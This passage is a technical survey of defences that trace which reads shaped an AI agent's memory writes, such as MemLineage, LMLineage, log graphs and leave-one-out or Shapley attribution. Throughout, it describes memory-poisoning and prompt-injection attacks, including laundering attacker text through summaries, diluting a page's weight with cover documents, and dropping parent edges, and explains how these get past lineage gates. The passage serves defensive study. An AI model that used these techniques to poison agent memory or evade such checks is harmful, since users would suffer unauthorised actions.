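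To test how the threshold interacts with the length of a chain, Ouyang and Hou start from an untrusted document and derive one entry from another for $K$ steps. They then check whether the last entry is still labelled untrusted. They use no actual judge here. A script sets the weights, and in the main example the weight of the $k$th edge is

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}.$$

The weights fall from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. The last edge has the lowest weight, so the label survives only if $0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1} > \tau$.

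| Steps in the chain | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested threshold at which the label survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

From this, Ouyang and Hou advise a threshold of at most 0.30 for chains of three steps and 0.10 for chains of five. These ceilings are lower than the last weights, 0.441 and 0.216, because they are the highest values below those weights among the seven thresholds tested: 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1. By the formula, 0.40 would also be safe for three steps and 0.20 for five. The paper's introduction gives 0.30 as the ceiling that a one-step measurement would suggest, but this conflicts with the paper's results, in which 0.50 still works at one step.

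Raising the threshold weakens the defence because it drops more edges. Someone who tested only single steps could choose 0.8 and lose the label at the second step. At a threshold of 1, even Coarse stops working, because its weights of 1 don't exceed the threshold.

It's less clear that actual scores would decline like this. Ouyang and Hou call the schedule realistic because a judge's confidence starts high and falls with each step. But the judge compares each entry with its own parent, not with the original web page. If the fifth summary is nearly a copy of the fourth, the last edge should score close to 1. Scores would fall if each summary mixed in more material from elsewhere, but then the parent's influence may really have weakened. In three of the five configurations they tested, including Coarse, chain length made no difference. A real judge's scores would probably go up and down, and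 the lowest score on the path would determine the outcome. Long chains would still be at greater risk, but the risk wouldn't follow this formula.

The test also can't show how many false edges a low threshold lets in, because every edge in the chain is a true one. Suppose the judge gives 0.15 to irrelevant pages because they share a subject with the note. A threshold of 0.10, chosen to protect five-step chains, keeps all of these pages, so the gate does no better than Coarse on them. A threshold of 0.30 drops them but loses the five-step chain. To choose between the two, an operator needs to know how a real judge scores reads that influenced the write and reads that didn't, which Ouyang and Hou did not measure.

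The operator also can't set the threshold at the cost ratio $c/M$ from the Airlock discussion, because that ratio is a cut-off for the probability of influence. A judge's score of 0.10 rates how much the read influenced the entry, and may not correspond to a 10% chance that it had any influence. The operator would first have to take many pairs that the judge scored near 0.10 and measure how often removing the read changes the write.

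Louck's threshold sweep gives some idea of how results vary with a working judge, though the judge scored malice rather than influence. It scored memories from 0 to 100 on three models, and Louck varied the score at which the defence blocked a memory. Blocking at 5 or above let through 3.7% of attacks but only 33% of legitimate actions. Blocking at 75 or above let through all the legitimate actions and 26% of the attacks. No setting stopped every attack while allowing all the legitimate actions. A judge of influence might separate its cases better, because a reworded attack often still resembles its source even when it looks harmless, but that would need testing.

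### When no parent passes

If no candidate exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou reason that the rule shouldn't assign an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that this is the most permissive choice for the gate. An entry that no untrusted source influenced gets the same label as one whose untrusted source the judge missed.

They show three ways to exploit this or the threshold itself, all with scripted weights:

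- The agent saves a note without listing the web page as a parent, and no retrieval precedes the write that would add it automatically. The harmful action goes ahead.
- The web page is on the list, but the attacker gets its weight down to 0.20 while trusted "cover" documents keep high weights. With a threshold of 0.30 the action goes ahead. When the page's weight is 0.50, the gate blocks it.
- The attacker's text passes through five summaries with declining weights, and the last edge falls below 0.30.

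The opposite default would label an entry untrusted whenever no parent passes the threshold. This would stop the attack with the missing parent and the one with five summaries, but not the one with cover documents, because those documents pass the threshold and the default doesn't apply. To stop that attack, Ouyang and Hou lower the threshold to 0, so that any positive weight keeps the edge. The judge then does little more than filter out parents it scores at exactly zero.

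The opposite default would also raise many false alarms, because many good entries have no strong parent. A user may dictate a standing instruction to email Adler an invoice every Friday, with no document involved. The model may write from general knowledge, or draw a little on each of ten reads. Ouyang and Hou found that refusing sensitive actions that rest on memories without parents blocked one of their four benign workflows, in which the agent sends an email that the user had asked for in an earlier memory. The user would have to confirm such actions or attach a trusted source to the memory.

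Suppose the bakery agent writes 100 entries, of which 30 have no parent above the threshold, and 2 of those 30 depend on an untrusted page. The trusted default misses both, while the untrusted default catches them but wrongly flags the other 28, which then pass their labels to later entries that draw on them. A compromise is to fall back on Coarse, so that an entry with no strong parent takes the riskiest label among all its candidates. If only 8 of the 30 had an untrusted page on their candidate lists, including the 2 affected ones, there would be 6 false alarms. Ouyang and Hou suggest using Coarse as a backup for the judge, but didn't test it. It wouldn't help if the untrusted page was missing from the candidate list.

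Louck, who proposes a rival defence, tested both defaults on three models. When the agent had laundered attacks by summarising them, 78% succeeded with the trusted default and none with the untrusted default. But with the untrusted default, the gate also blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive. When a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text, 74% of attacks succeeded under either default. In that case the edge exists but leads to a source wrongly labelled as trusted, so changing the default or the threshold can't help.

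The 78% mostly reflects how often the models attempted the attacker's action, because Louck's setup assumes that summarising erases the edge, and a gate that then trusts by default offers no defence. Louck's larger test on eight models fits this reading. Without any defence, 74% of attacks by summary succeeded, as did 68% by tool and 61% by faked agreement between several sources. The gate that tracks lineage let through 47% on average, as expected if it stopped every attack by faked agreement and none of the others. Coarse would have kept the edge from the web page to the summary, provided that the page was among the candidates. The comparison is therefore good evidence of the downside of each default once an edge is lost, but not of how often edges are lost.

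### Attack and utility results

The main experiment in Ouyang and Hou tests three scripted attacks on an undefended agent, an agent that only checks signatures, and an agent with the full MemLineage system. In the first attack, an outsider plants entries without a valid key. In the second, poisoned entries arrive through a legitimate channel, so the agent signs them itself. The third is the laundered summary. All three succeed against the undefended agent. Checking signatures stops only the first attack, and MemLineage stops all three.

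A two-session example shows where the difference comes from. In the first session, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary has no recorded parents and counts as trusted, so the email goes out. MemLineage keeps an edge linking the summary to the vendor's document, so it labels the summary external and blocks the email.

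All of these results come from Coarse, with a weight of 1 for every parent. They support recording parents and carrying labels forward between sessions, but they don't show whether scoring the parents is worthwhile. When Ouyang and Hou did vary the scores, they used a script to supply them. This is a reasonable way to check the propagation rule and makes the results exactly repeatable, but it can't test a judge's accuracy. Their runs on hosted models measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether a judge identified the right parents.

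The utility results have a similar limit. MemLineage allowed all four benign workflows. In two of them the agent sends an email based on trusted memories, and in the other two it answers a harmless question from an outside document or a summary of one. A simpler defence, which withholds all stored memories, also stopped every attack but broke all four workflows. However, Coarse raises a false alarm when an irrelevant untrusted document is in the context as the agent saves a memory that it later acts on, and none of the workflows includes this situation. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that false alarms are rare, and the finding that a threshold of 0 preserves all four workflows gives little evidence of how often that threshold would cause false alarms in practice.

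A separate test did mix trusted and untrusted material. It used 13 legitimate actions, such as paying a bill while an untrusted note is also in the context. A gate that treats the whole context as tainted allowed none of them. Ouyang and Hou instead checked each parameter of the tool call separately, which allowed 9 of the 13 actions and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. For example, their policy lets a payment's recipient come from a trusted bill or the user's request, but not from an outside to-do list. If the agent proposes the attacker's account number and the bill contains the correct one, the software substitutes the number from the bill and lets the payment proceed.

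So precision improved because the question was narrower, not because of the threshold. Finding the source of an account number is much easier than finding which reads influenced a payment, because the agent has to copy the number exactly. The approach requires someone to label the trusted sources in advance, and it would be much harder to apply to a free-text memory or email, where the error can be in any sentence.

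Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, compared their own memory system with an adapted version of MemLineage on 2,700 synthetic tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the adapted MemLineage, the agent took a forbidden action in 22% of the tasks with poisoned memories and completed 88% of the clean tasks. With an ordinary shared memory, the figures were 31% and 89%. But the adaptation checks lineage only before high-risk actions, and an agent with no stored memory took a forbidden action in 34% of the poisoned tasks. Many of the failures therefore probably had nothing to do with a missed edge, and the 22% is a poor guide to how often MemLineage's scores would miss one.

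## LMLineage and run logs: matching what was read with what was written

Comparing the text of a write with the text of each read avoids the extra call that a judge model adds to every write and the access to model internals that attention scores require. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) describes a system that runs beside an agent and links each sentence the agent writes to the passage it most resembles. One motivation for the system was an incident in which an assistant's software shortened its context and lost the instruction "do not delete", after which the assistant deleted business emails. Some links need no text comparison because the log already records them, as when an agent saves a note under a name and later fetches it by that name.

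### From a sentence to its source

LMLineage works in five steps:

1. It splits the inputs and the output into sentences. Each input sentence carries a label with its type of source, its exact origin (such as a web address) and a confidence, which starts at 1.
2. For each document, it compares every word of the output sentence with every word of the document, using embeddings. These are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.
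3. It uses those word scores to find the window, or run of consecutive words, that best covers the output sentence.
4. It computes an embedding for the whole sentence and for each document's best window, and picks the document whose window is most similar.
5. It copies that window's labels to the output sentence, multiplies their confidence by the similarity, and assigns whatever is left to the model's own knowledge.

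The score for a window $w$ and an output sentence $s$ in the third step is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} \max_{u \in w} \cos(t,u) \times \sqrt{|w|}.$$

For each word $t$ of the sentence, it takes the best match $u$ in the window, averages these matches, and multiplies by the square root of the window's length. As printed, the formula always gives the whole document the highest score, because extra words never lower the best matches and always increase the square root. A 9-word window with an average match of 0.8 scores 2.4, and a 400-word window containing it scores at least 16. Hou and colleagues assume windows about as long as the sentence, so the software must have a length limit that the formula omits.

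In one recorded session, LMLineage attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge. The 28% is just 1 minus the similarity, so the model gets a large share if the bakery agent heavily rewords the note about Corvin, even though the model had no prior information about Corvin. The model gets almost no share if its sentence happens to match the note, even if it would have written 3 days without the note.

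The confidence also shrinks with each rewording, because a sentence that later becomes an input keeps its reduced labels. At a similarity of 0.72 per step, the original source's confidence falls to 0.37 after three steps and 0.19 after five. An exact copy keeps its full confidence no matter how many agents pass it on. MemLineage's experiment had to assume a decline like this, but in LMLineage it follows from how the labels are calculated.

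Labelling sentences separately has an advantage over linking whole documents. If a customer summary is faulty but a phone call used only the number from it, the labels can show that the fault didn't affect the call, because the number is still linked to its own source.

### A copy, a paraphrase and a decision

Suppose the faulty note reads "Corvin delivers in 3 days", and the agent makes three writes because of it.

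The first is a calendar entry that repeats the note word for word. Any text comparison will find this edge. But if another document contains the same sentence, matching can't determine which of the two the agent relied on, or whether it needed either.

The second is an email telling Adler, "Your flour will reach you by Friday." It shares no words with the note, so a search for copied text misses the connection. Embeddings can detect that both are about delivery. But Adler's own request for flour by Friday is much closer to the email, and LMLineage keeps only the closest document. It would probably link the email to the request and leave out the note, even though the note made the promise wrong.

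The third is an order for 40 sacks from supplier S-114. The quantity comes from Adler's request and the supplier code from a directory. The agent chose this supplier because of the note. Matching would link the order to the request and the directory but not to the note, even with a better embedding, because nothing in the order resembles the note.

Hou and colleagues confirm that shared wording is a poor guide to paraphrase. On at least 67 of their 71 annotated sentences, two standard measures of shared wording fell below published thresholds for plagiarism or near-duplicates. When they replaced 75% of the words in a text, chosen at random, the wording score fell from 1.00 to 0.26, but the embedding score fell only to 0.95.

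They treat this as a strength of embeddings. But a sentence that has lost three quarters of its words at random no longer means the same thing, so a score of 0.95 is also a reason for caution. A measure this tolerant is likely to link texts that only share a subject, and it may barely distinguish "3 days" from "13 days".

### The test on 71 sentences

The annotated set contains 71 sentences that Qwen3.6-35B wrote, using web pages, to answer ten questions in Chinese about subjects such as office work and travel. An annotator, helped by a language model, marked each sentence's main source as the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. The reported agreement is between two passes of the same procedure, not between independent annotators.

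Three other models then answered the same ten questions, and Hou and colleagues scored LMLineage on these new answers. They compared it with line matching, a simpler method that picks the most similar input sentence for each output sentence.

| Model that wrote the answers | Correct source, LMLineage | Correct source, line matching | Web sentences found, LMLineage | Web sentences found, line matching |
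|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (63 sentences) | 79% | 41% | 60% | 60% |
| qwen3.8-27b (65 sentences) | 72% | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| deepseek-v4-flash (70 sentences) | 66% | 57% | 86% | 86% |

LMLineage was more accurate than line matching for all three models, and it took 12 to 15 seconds rather than 206 to 355. The percentages are less reliable as estimates of accuracy, because the labels belong to the original 71 sentences, and the fifth sentence of a new answer may have a different source from the fifth sentence of the old one. Accuracy was lower in longer sessions. When Hou and colleagues joined the cases into sessions of 3, 10 and 40 turns, LMLineage found the right type of source for 55% to 63% of gpt-4o-mini's sentences.

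These figures are for the finer level of detail, which separates the prompt, the web and the model. For the coarser level, which separates only input from model knowledge, Hou and colleagues report calibration error instead of accuracy. This is the average gap between a method's stated confidence and how often it is right. At the coarse level, it was about 0.18 for both methods. At the fine level, it was about 0.10 for line matching but 0.45 to 0.47 for LMLineage, so LMLineage's confidences are close to useless for deciding which source a sentence came from.

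Low similarities may be part of the reason. The best window's similarity averaged 0.21, and at that value the fifth step assigns 79% of a sentence to the model's own knowledge. An operator who kept only edges with confidence above 0.30 could lose a large share of the correct ones.

### Why more comparisons found the wrong source

In a typical case, the user's prompt had 2 or 3 sentences and the web page had between 1,000 and 6,000. Line matching picks the single highest score, so the page is much more likely than the prompt to produce a high score by chance. This is a multiple-comparisons problem.

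Suppose an output sentence comes from the prompt, and its true source scores 0.7. Suppose also that an unrelated sentence has a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than that. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ unrelated sentences beats the true source is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

For a page of 3,000 sentences this is about 95%, so line matching almost always attributes the write to the web. Sentences on a real page repeat each other, so there are fewer independent chances, but the page still has a large advantage.

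This bias lowers accuracy because it labels some sentences from the prompt or the model as coming from the web. It should also raise the share of true web sentences that the method finds, since a method that always answered "web" would find all of them. Hou and colleagues say that it did, but the share rose for only one of the three models. That rise, from 60% to 80%, could reflect just one more sentence found (4 of 5 instead of 3 of 5), because the reported percentages are consistent with very small counts.

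LMLineage compares one window per document, which greatly reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the best window on a long page is still chosen from thousands of positions. Chance matters less here than in line matching because LMLineage uses one score to pick the window and another to compare documents.

A further test suggests that LMLineage also misses sources that were in use. Hou and colleagues built ten sessions of six turns, in which the user asks about one web page for three turns and then changes the subject. LMLineage was supposed to detect when the page fell out of use. In seven of the ten sessions, it never recorded that the page had been in use, because the answers resembled the user's question more than they resembled the page.

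They describe this as conservative, because the system never discarded a page that the agent still needed. But it is dangerous for someone tracing an error. If the first page had contained a false claim, following LMLineage's edges forward from it would have found no affected sentences in those seven sessions.

### Edges that the log already contains

Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, build graphs from logs without comparing any meanings. They connect each event to the next, and then add edges by four rules:

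- A write to a stored record connects to later reads of the same record.
- A tool result that returns an identifier, such as a transaction number, connects to a later event whose recorded source identifiers include it.
- Tool calls that the model issued in one message connect to that message.
- A tool call connects to its result.

An agent might read a malicious instruction, save it in a note at step 6 and fetch the note at step 24, just before sending an email. The same note appears in the log entries for steps 6 and 24, so the first rule connects them directly.

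This edge from a write to a later read is certain. It is harder to tell whether the email depended on the fetched note, and the shared name gives no evidence about that. Of the four rules, only the identifier rule gives much evidence about which reads shaped a write. If a 16-digit account number appears in one tool result and then in a payment, the number almost certainly came from that result. Short identifiers are weaker evidence, because "7" will match many things by chance. Even a long identifier is ambiguous if two reads contain it, and a match does not explain why the agent decided to pay.

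Hossain and Haldar applied the rules to 360 runs of four models on tasks with planted instructions. They measured the shortest path from each planted instruction to a sensitive action (sending an email or creating a report). Over 454 pairs, the median distance was 23 steps in the plain sequence of events and 12 with the edges the rules added. The added edges shortened the path in 97% of pairs, or 91% without the edges between calls and their results. Without those edges, the rules shortened only 34% of paths in a set of banking tasks, where the agent had no notes to save and fetch.

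Hossain and Haldar note that a shorter path does not show that the instruction had any effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the added edges shortened all 180 paths, but the attack succeeded in only 1 of 180 runs. For the two OpenAI models, they found no clear link between how much a path shortened and whether the attack succeeded, after controlling for the number of steps, the kind of attack and the model.

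Their graph also can't provide a useful blast radius as it stands, because it keeps the edges from each event to the next, which give every read a path to every later write in the run. They therefore use distance, and block a sensitive action if it is too close to untrusted text. With a limit of 2 steps, the added edges blocked 5 more attacks than the sequence edges alone, and no more legitimate actions. With a limit of 8 steps, they blocked 48 more attacks, but also 15 more of the 73 legitimate actions. Tracing an error would require dropping the sequence edges, but the graph would then miss any influence that left no identifier or shared record.

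### Dropping edges by type

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that builds a graph of agent runs. Each node is a whole run, and edges are sorted by whether one run contains another, spawns it, delegates a task to it, or is the original that the other replays. Each edge is also marked to show whether the software observed it during the run or inferred it afterwards.

The blast-radius query skips delegation edges. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reasons that a delegated task runs independently of its parent's main computation, so including it would exaggerate the damage. The query filters reads for relevance by edge type alone, without checking content.

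This can fail. If the bakery agent has read the faulty note and asks another agent to book a van for Friday, the booking is wrong because of the note, and the error was passed on through the delegation. Skipping the delegation edge is safe only if another edge records the data that the parent handed over. Airlock has separate edges for data and authority, so it can ignore who gave an order and still trace what the order contained. NovaFabric's edges for data that a run consumed or produced could serve the same purpose if the recorder captures the instruction as data.

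Seyedkazemi Ardebili timed the query but did not measure whether the runs it lists were affected. On a synthetic graph of 10 million edges, 99% of queries finished within about 46 milliseconds. An earlier draft also reported that the graph had linked all 20 worker runs to their parent. He withdrew that figure after finding that the query had failed and the saved records could not represent the relation between parent and child.

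An October 2026 report on a later release, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), describes a working test of that link through a different part of the software. It also lists edges that distinguish the run that wrote a memory from the runs that read it. An operator can use these edges to find every run that received a poisoned memory, but like Airlock's data edges, they don't record whether a run used what it received.

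All of this depends on a complete log. An early build of NovaFabric lost every network event, file event and human approval while appearing to work normally. A missing event can't have edges in the graph, and an operator looking at the graph can't tell that anything is missing.

### What the order of events can't establish

If a log records only the names and times of tool calls, the remaining evidence is their order. A detector for poisoned memories, proposed in June 2026, relied on that order. An attacker plants a rule in an agent's memory, such as an instruction to send reports to an outside address. In a later session, the agent recalls the rule and sends the email. The detector raises an alarm when a memory recall comes before an email.

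The rule flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and 40 of 601 failed ones, but this test included no ordinary work. An agent that looks up a customer's address and then writes to the customer produces the same sequence of calls as an attack. In ordinary sessions, the false-alarm rate was between 25% and 58%, depending on the model. If 1 session in 100 is an attack, a rate of 25% gives about 25 false alarms for each real attack flagged.

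The detector's designers had recommended it as a first filter before a check on the email's recipient. They withdrew that advice, partly because the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate external emails they tried. They also withdrew the suggestion that a logged recall identifies the source of an attack.

A narrower claim survived, which is that if the agent can reach the planted rule only through a logged recall, a recall must appear before the harmful email. One did in all 289 successful attacks checked. But the log doesn't show whether that recall returned the planted rule or whether the email used what it returned. In one set of 40 successful attacks, the instruction reached the agent by another route. In 12 of those, the agent still recalled some harmless facts before sending the email, so a graph based on order would attribute the email to those facts.

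A follow-up experiment put the instruction in the context every time and varied only what the memory held. The agents retrieved the instruction from memory in all 108 trials where it was stored and in none of the 108 where it wasn't. The designers had also claimed that agents given the instruction directly tend not to look it up in memory, but the earlier agents didn't retrieve it because their memories had never contained it.

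Many harnesses insert memories into the context without any call by the agent. The log then contains no recall, and the order of events doesn't show that the memory was there. Recording each inserted memory as a read would put it back on the list of candidate parents. Someone would still need the contents to decide whether the email depended on it, and for a decision like the choice of supplier S-114, even the contents would not be enough.

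## Removing a read and measuring the change

Nothing in the order to supplier S-114 resembles the note about Corvin, so comparing texts can't show that the agent chose the supplier because of the note. Removing the note and checking whether the model would still place the order can show this. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this check that takes less compute, for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It keeps the finished text and measures how much less likely that text becomes when one document is removed.

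Let $y$ be a text of $|y|$ tokens that the model wrote in response to a request $q$ with the documents $C$ in context. The raw score of a document $d$ is

$$a(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid q, C) - \log p(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})\Big],$$

where $C \setminus \{d\}$ is the context without $d$. To compute either term, the model reads the finished text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. This takes one pass per version of the context and generates nothing, so $k$ documents need $k+1$ passes, which can run in parallel.

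Suppose the Friday promise is 8 tokens long and the agent had its four usual reads:

| Read removed | Log-probability of the promise | Fall per token | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | | |
| Adler's email | −14.0 | 1.0 | 66% |
| Note about Corvin | −10.0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Price list | −6.1 | 0.0125 | 1% |
| Message about yeast | −5.9 | −0.0125 | 0% |

Without the note, the promise is $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely. Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They count a document as used if its share exceeds $0.555\,k^{-0.633}$, where $k$ is the number of documents. This threshold is 0.23 for 4 documents and 0.07 for 24, so here the email and the note count as used. The fixed total is a drawback, as it is with averaged attention, because if 24 documents mattered equally, each would have a share of 0.04 and none would count.

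Reads that affect many words also tend to get larger shares. Suppose the agent writes a 200-token email in which the note determines only the date. If removing the note lowers the date's probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the log-probability falls by 4.5. Removing a template that shapes every sentence could easily lower it by 100. The note's share would then be about 4%, even though the date is what matters to Adler.

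Scoring each sentence separately helps with this but causes another problem, because the model predicts each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of the same email. If the email says "Corvin delivers in 3 days" and then "so you will have the flour by Friday", the model can predict the second sentence from the first. The note then scores close to zero on the second sentence, even though the note caused the error in it. The same happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats tracing an answer to the model's reasoning as a separate task. For an agent, one would have to score the reasoning and the write together, or trace the write to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the reads.

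### How well the probe finds the right documents

Liu and colleagues tested the probe on contexts in which two documents contained different correct answers and the rest were padding. They report the AUC, the probability that a method scores a random document with an answer above a random padding document, so guessing gives 0.5.

When the padding came from unrelated questions, keyword matching and embedding similarity between question and document had AUCs close to 1 in contexts of 24 documents, compared with 0.83 for the probe. The researchers then used padding that was about the same question but didn't contain an answer. In contexts of 3 documents, keyword matching fell to 0.44 and embedding similarity to 0.48, while the probe scored 0.88. The probe still scored 0.82 with 24 documents. An agent's context is usually more like the second test, because the retriever has already picked reads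 that resemble the task. A relevance gate tested only against unrelated reads may therefore be much worse than it seems.

With an AUC of 0.82, about four of the 22 padding documents still outrank the average answer-bearing document. A threshold low enough to keep most true parents would therefore probably include several false ones.

Like human annotations, the labels in this test record what a document contains, not whether it influenced the reply, so the false-positive rate is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues set a threshold at the score that 5% of unrelated documents exceed, then applied it to documents about the same question that contained no answer. Up to 37% of these exceeded the threshold when the model had written its own reply from the context, but the rate stayed close to 5% when the researchers held the text fixed. They attribute the increase to the longer, more hedged replies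 that models write from larger contexts, but accept that the padding may have shaped those replies. Agents always write from their own context, so the 37% figure is more relevant to them, and some unknown part of it is real influence.

If the probe is roughly right, it also suggests how many delivered reads matter. Among documents that didn't repeat one another, it counted 58% as used in contexts of 2 (about one document) and 16% in contexts of 24 (about four). Treating every delivered document as used would then have a precision of about 0.16 in the larger contexts. But some of the decline may come from shares shrinking as documents are added.

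The validation covers question answering with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It doesn't include tool calls or saved memories.

### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that removes many sources at a time. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite removed random subsets of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and recorded how likely the original answer remained. It did this 32 times and then fitted a linear model:

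$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if not, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left side is the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than a probability does.

Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights and a constant from 32 measurements. ContextCite uses LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sources matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was common. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

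The penalty acts as a read-relevance gate because a larger penalty drops more weak edges. It's likely to drop true parents when an agent writes a weekly summary that draws a little on each of forty messages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also proposed testing such scores against the model's own behaviour, which avoids the problem with content labels. One test is to remove the highest-scoring sources together and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Another is to use the scores to predict the effects of new random removals, then compare the predicted ranking with the measured one.

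Later methods mostly reduce the number of removals. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn. It can score large blocks of text before the sentences within them, or use a smaller model as a proxy for the one that wrote the answer. Smaller proxies matched the original model's scores less closely.

The head weights that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* learns in advance avoid removals for new outputs altogether. With $\theta_{\ell h}$ as the weight of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score of a source $s$ is

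$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\text{attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the output. ContextCite has to fit new weights for every answer, whereas these are fixed for a given model.

The newest result, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), concerns how few model calls are enough. The method gives each token a removal level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), set by weakening the model's attention to the token. A single backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every token's removal level. These slopes can underestimate the effect of a full removal, so the method also measures how they change when all the levels move in random directions.

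Liaw and colleagues prove that this method estimates every token's leave-one-out effect, to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls. The number of calls doesn't depend on the length of the context, and no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce it by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order terms of the output's Taylor expansion shrink quickly. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this assumption.

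For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the expression comes to about 215 times an unknown constant. That would be a large saving for someone who wants a score for each token in a 100,000-token context. It saves nothing for an agent with 50 reads, because removing each read in turn takes only 51 passes.

### Two reads with the same error

Suppose two notes both say that Corvin delivers in 3 days, and the agent promises the flour by Friday in 90% of runs if it has at least one note and in 10% if it has neither. Leave-one-out gives each note a score of zero, although together they raise the rate by 80 percentage points.

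The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging a read's effect over every order in which the reads could join the context. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ reads and $v(S)$ is the probability of the write with only the reads in $S$, the value of read $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Each note adds 0.8 when it comes first, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing when it comes second. Its average contribution is therefore 0.4, and the two notes' values add up to the full effect of 0.8.

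Removing random halves of the context gives a similar result, because one note is sometimes missing when the other's effect is measured. The table shows how the scores change with the number of copies. For simplicity, the column for random halves uses a linear fit to the probability itself, so ContextCite's numbers would differ.

| Copies of the error | Leave-one-out, per copy | Random halves, per copy | Shapley value, per copy | Removing all copies together |
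|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Shapley values suit questions about credit, such as how to divide a payment between sources, but they are less suited to finding every affected write. If five reads contain copies of the same error, each gets slightly less than 0.2 of the credit. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 would then drop all five edges, even though the promise depends almost entirely on that error. This case is realistic because agents often save the same fact in several summaries.

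Removing the faulty record and all its copies together is a better way to find affected writes, and it takes only one extra pass per write. This requires finding the copies first, which text matching does fairly well. If the second note is sound, however, it should stay in the context. Leave-one-out's score of zero is then correct for repair, because the promise has independent support.

A Shapley value also can't distinguish two notes that repeat each other from two that the agent needs together. Suppose the agent promises Friday only if it has both the delivery time and a note that the flour is in stock. Each note again gets 0.4, but correcting either one would now prevent the promise, whereas with duplicates the operator has to correct both. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases because it gives each note 0.8 when the agent needs both and zero when they are duplicates.

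Liu and colleagues tested their probe on contexts in which several documents repeated the same answers. The documents it ranked highest contained 79% of the answers, compared with 65% for a random ranking and 75% for ContextCite. Leave-one-out probably did better than it would have if every duplicate scored zero, because real duplicates are not fully redundant. A second copy makes the model a little more confident, so removing it still lowers the likelihood. But a method can get a perfect score on this test by finding one copy of each answer, so the result doesn't show how many second copies the probe missed, which an operator tracing an error would also want.

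### Re-scoring the old write or generating a new one

The probe and ContextCite both re-score the agent's original write. The alternative is to have the model write again without the read and compare the results.

Re-scoring is more precise than fresh runs for a short tool call in a fixed format. If the agent picks Corvin with probability 0.6 with the note and 0.3 without it, two passes give both numbers almost exactly. With $r$ fresh runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.45/r}$, so reducing it to 5 percentage points takes 180 runs per side.

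For free text, re-scoring partly measures wording. If removing a style guide changes "Your flour will reach you by Friday" to "We'll get the flour to you by Friday", the original sentence becomes much less likely, but the promise is the same. Re-scoring also doesn't show what the agent would have done instead, such as writing to the mill to ask. Fresh runs show this, but someone has to decide which runs produced the same write.

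Using only a few fresh runs produces many false edges. Suppose the agent makes a certain write 60% of the time, and a read has no effect on it. With five runs that include the read and five that omit it, removing the read will appear to lower the rate by 40 percentage points or more about one time in six. If a drop that large counts as an edge, 50 irrelevant reads will produce about eight false parents.

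The cost also depends on whether the operator already knows which read is faulty. For a write with 50 reads in its context:

| Method | Model calls for one write | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score without one known faulty read | 2 passes | Token probabilities |
| Re-score without each read in turn | 51 passes | Token probabilities |
| ContextCite with 32 removals | 32 passes | Token probabilities |
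| Learned attention weights, after training | None beyond the original run | Attention weights |
| 180 fresh runs per side for one known faulty read | 360 generations | Text only |
| 180 fresh runs per version, each read in turn | 9,180 generations | Text only |
| Exact Shapley values by re-scoring | About $10^{15}$ passes | Token probabilities |

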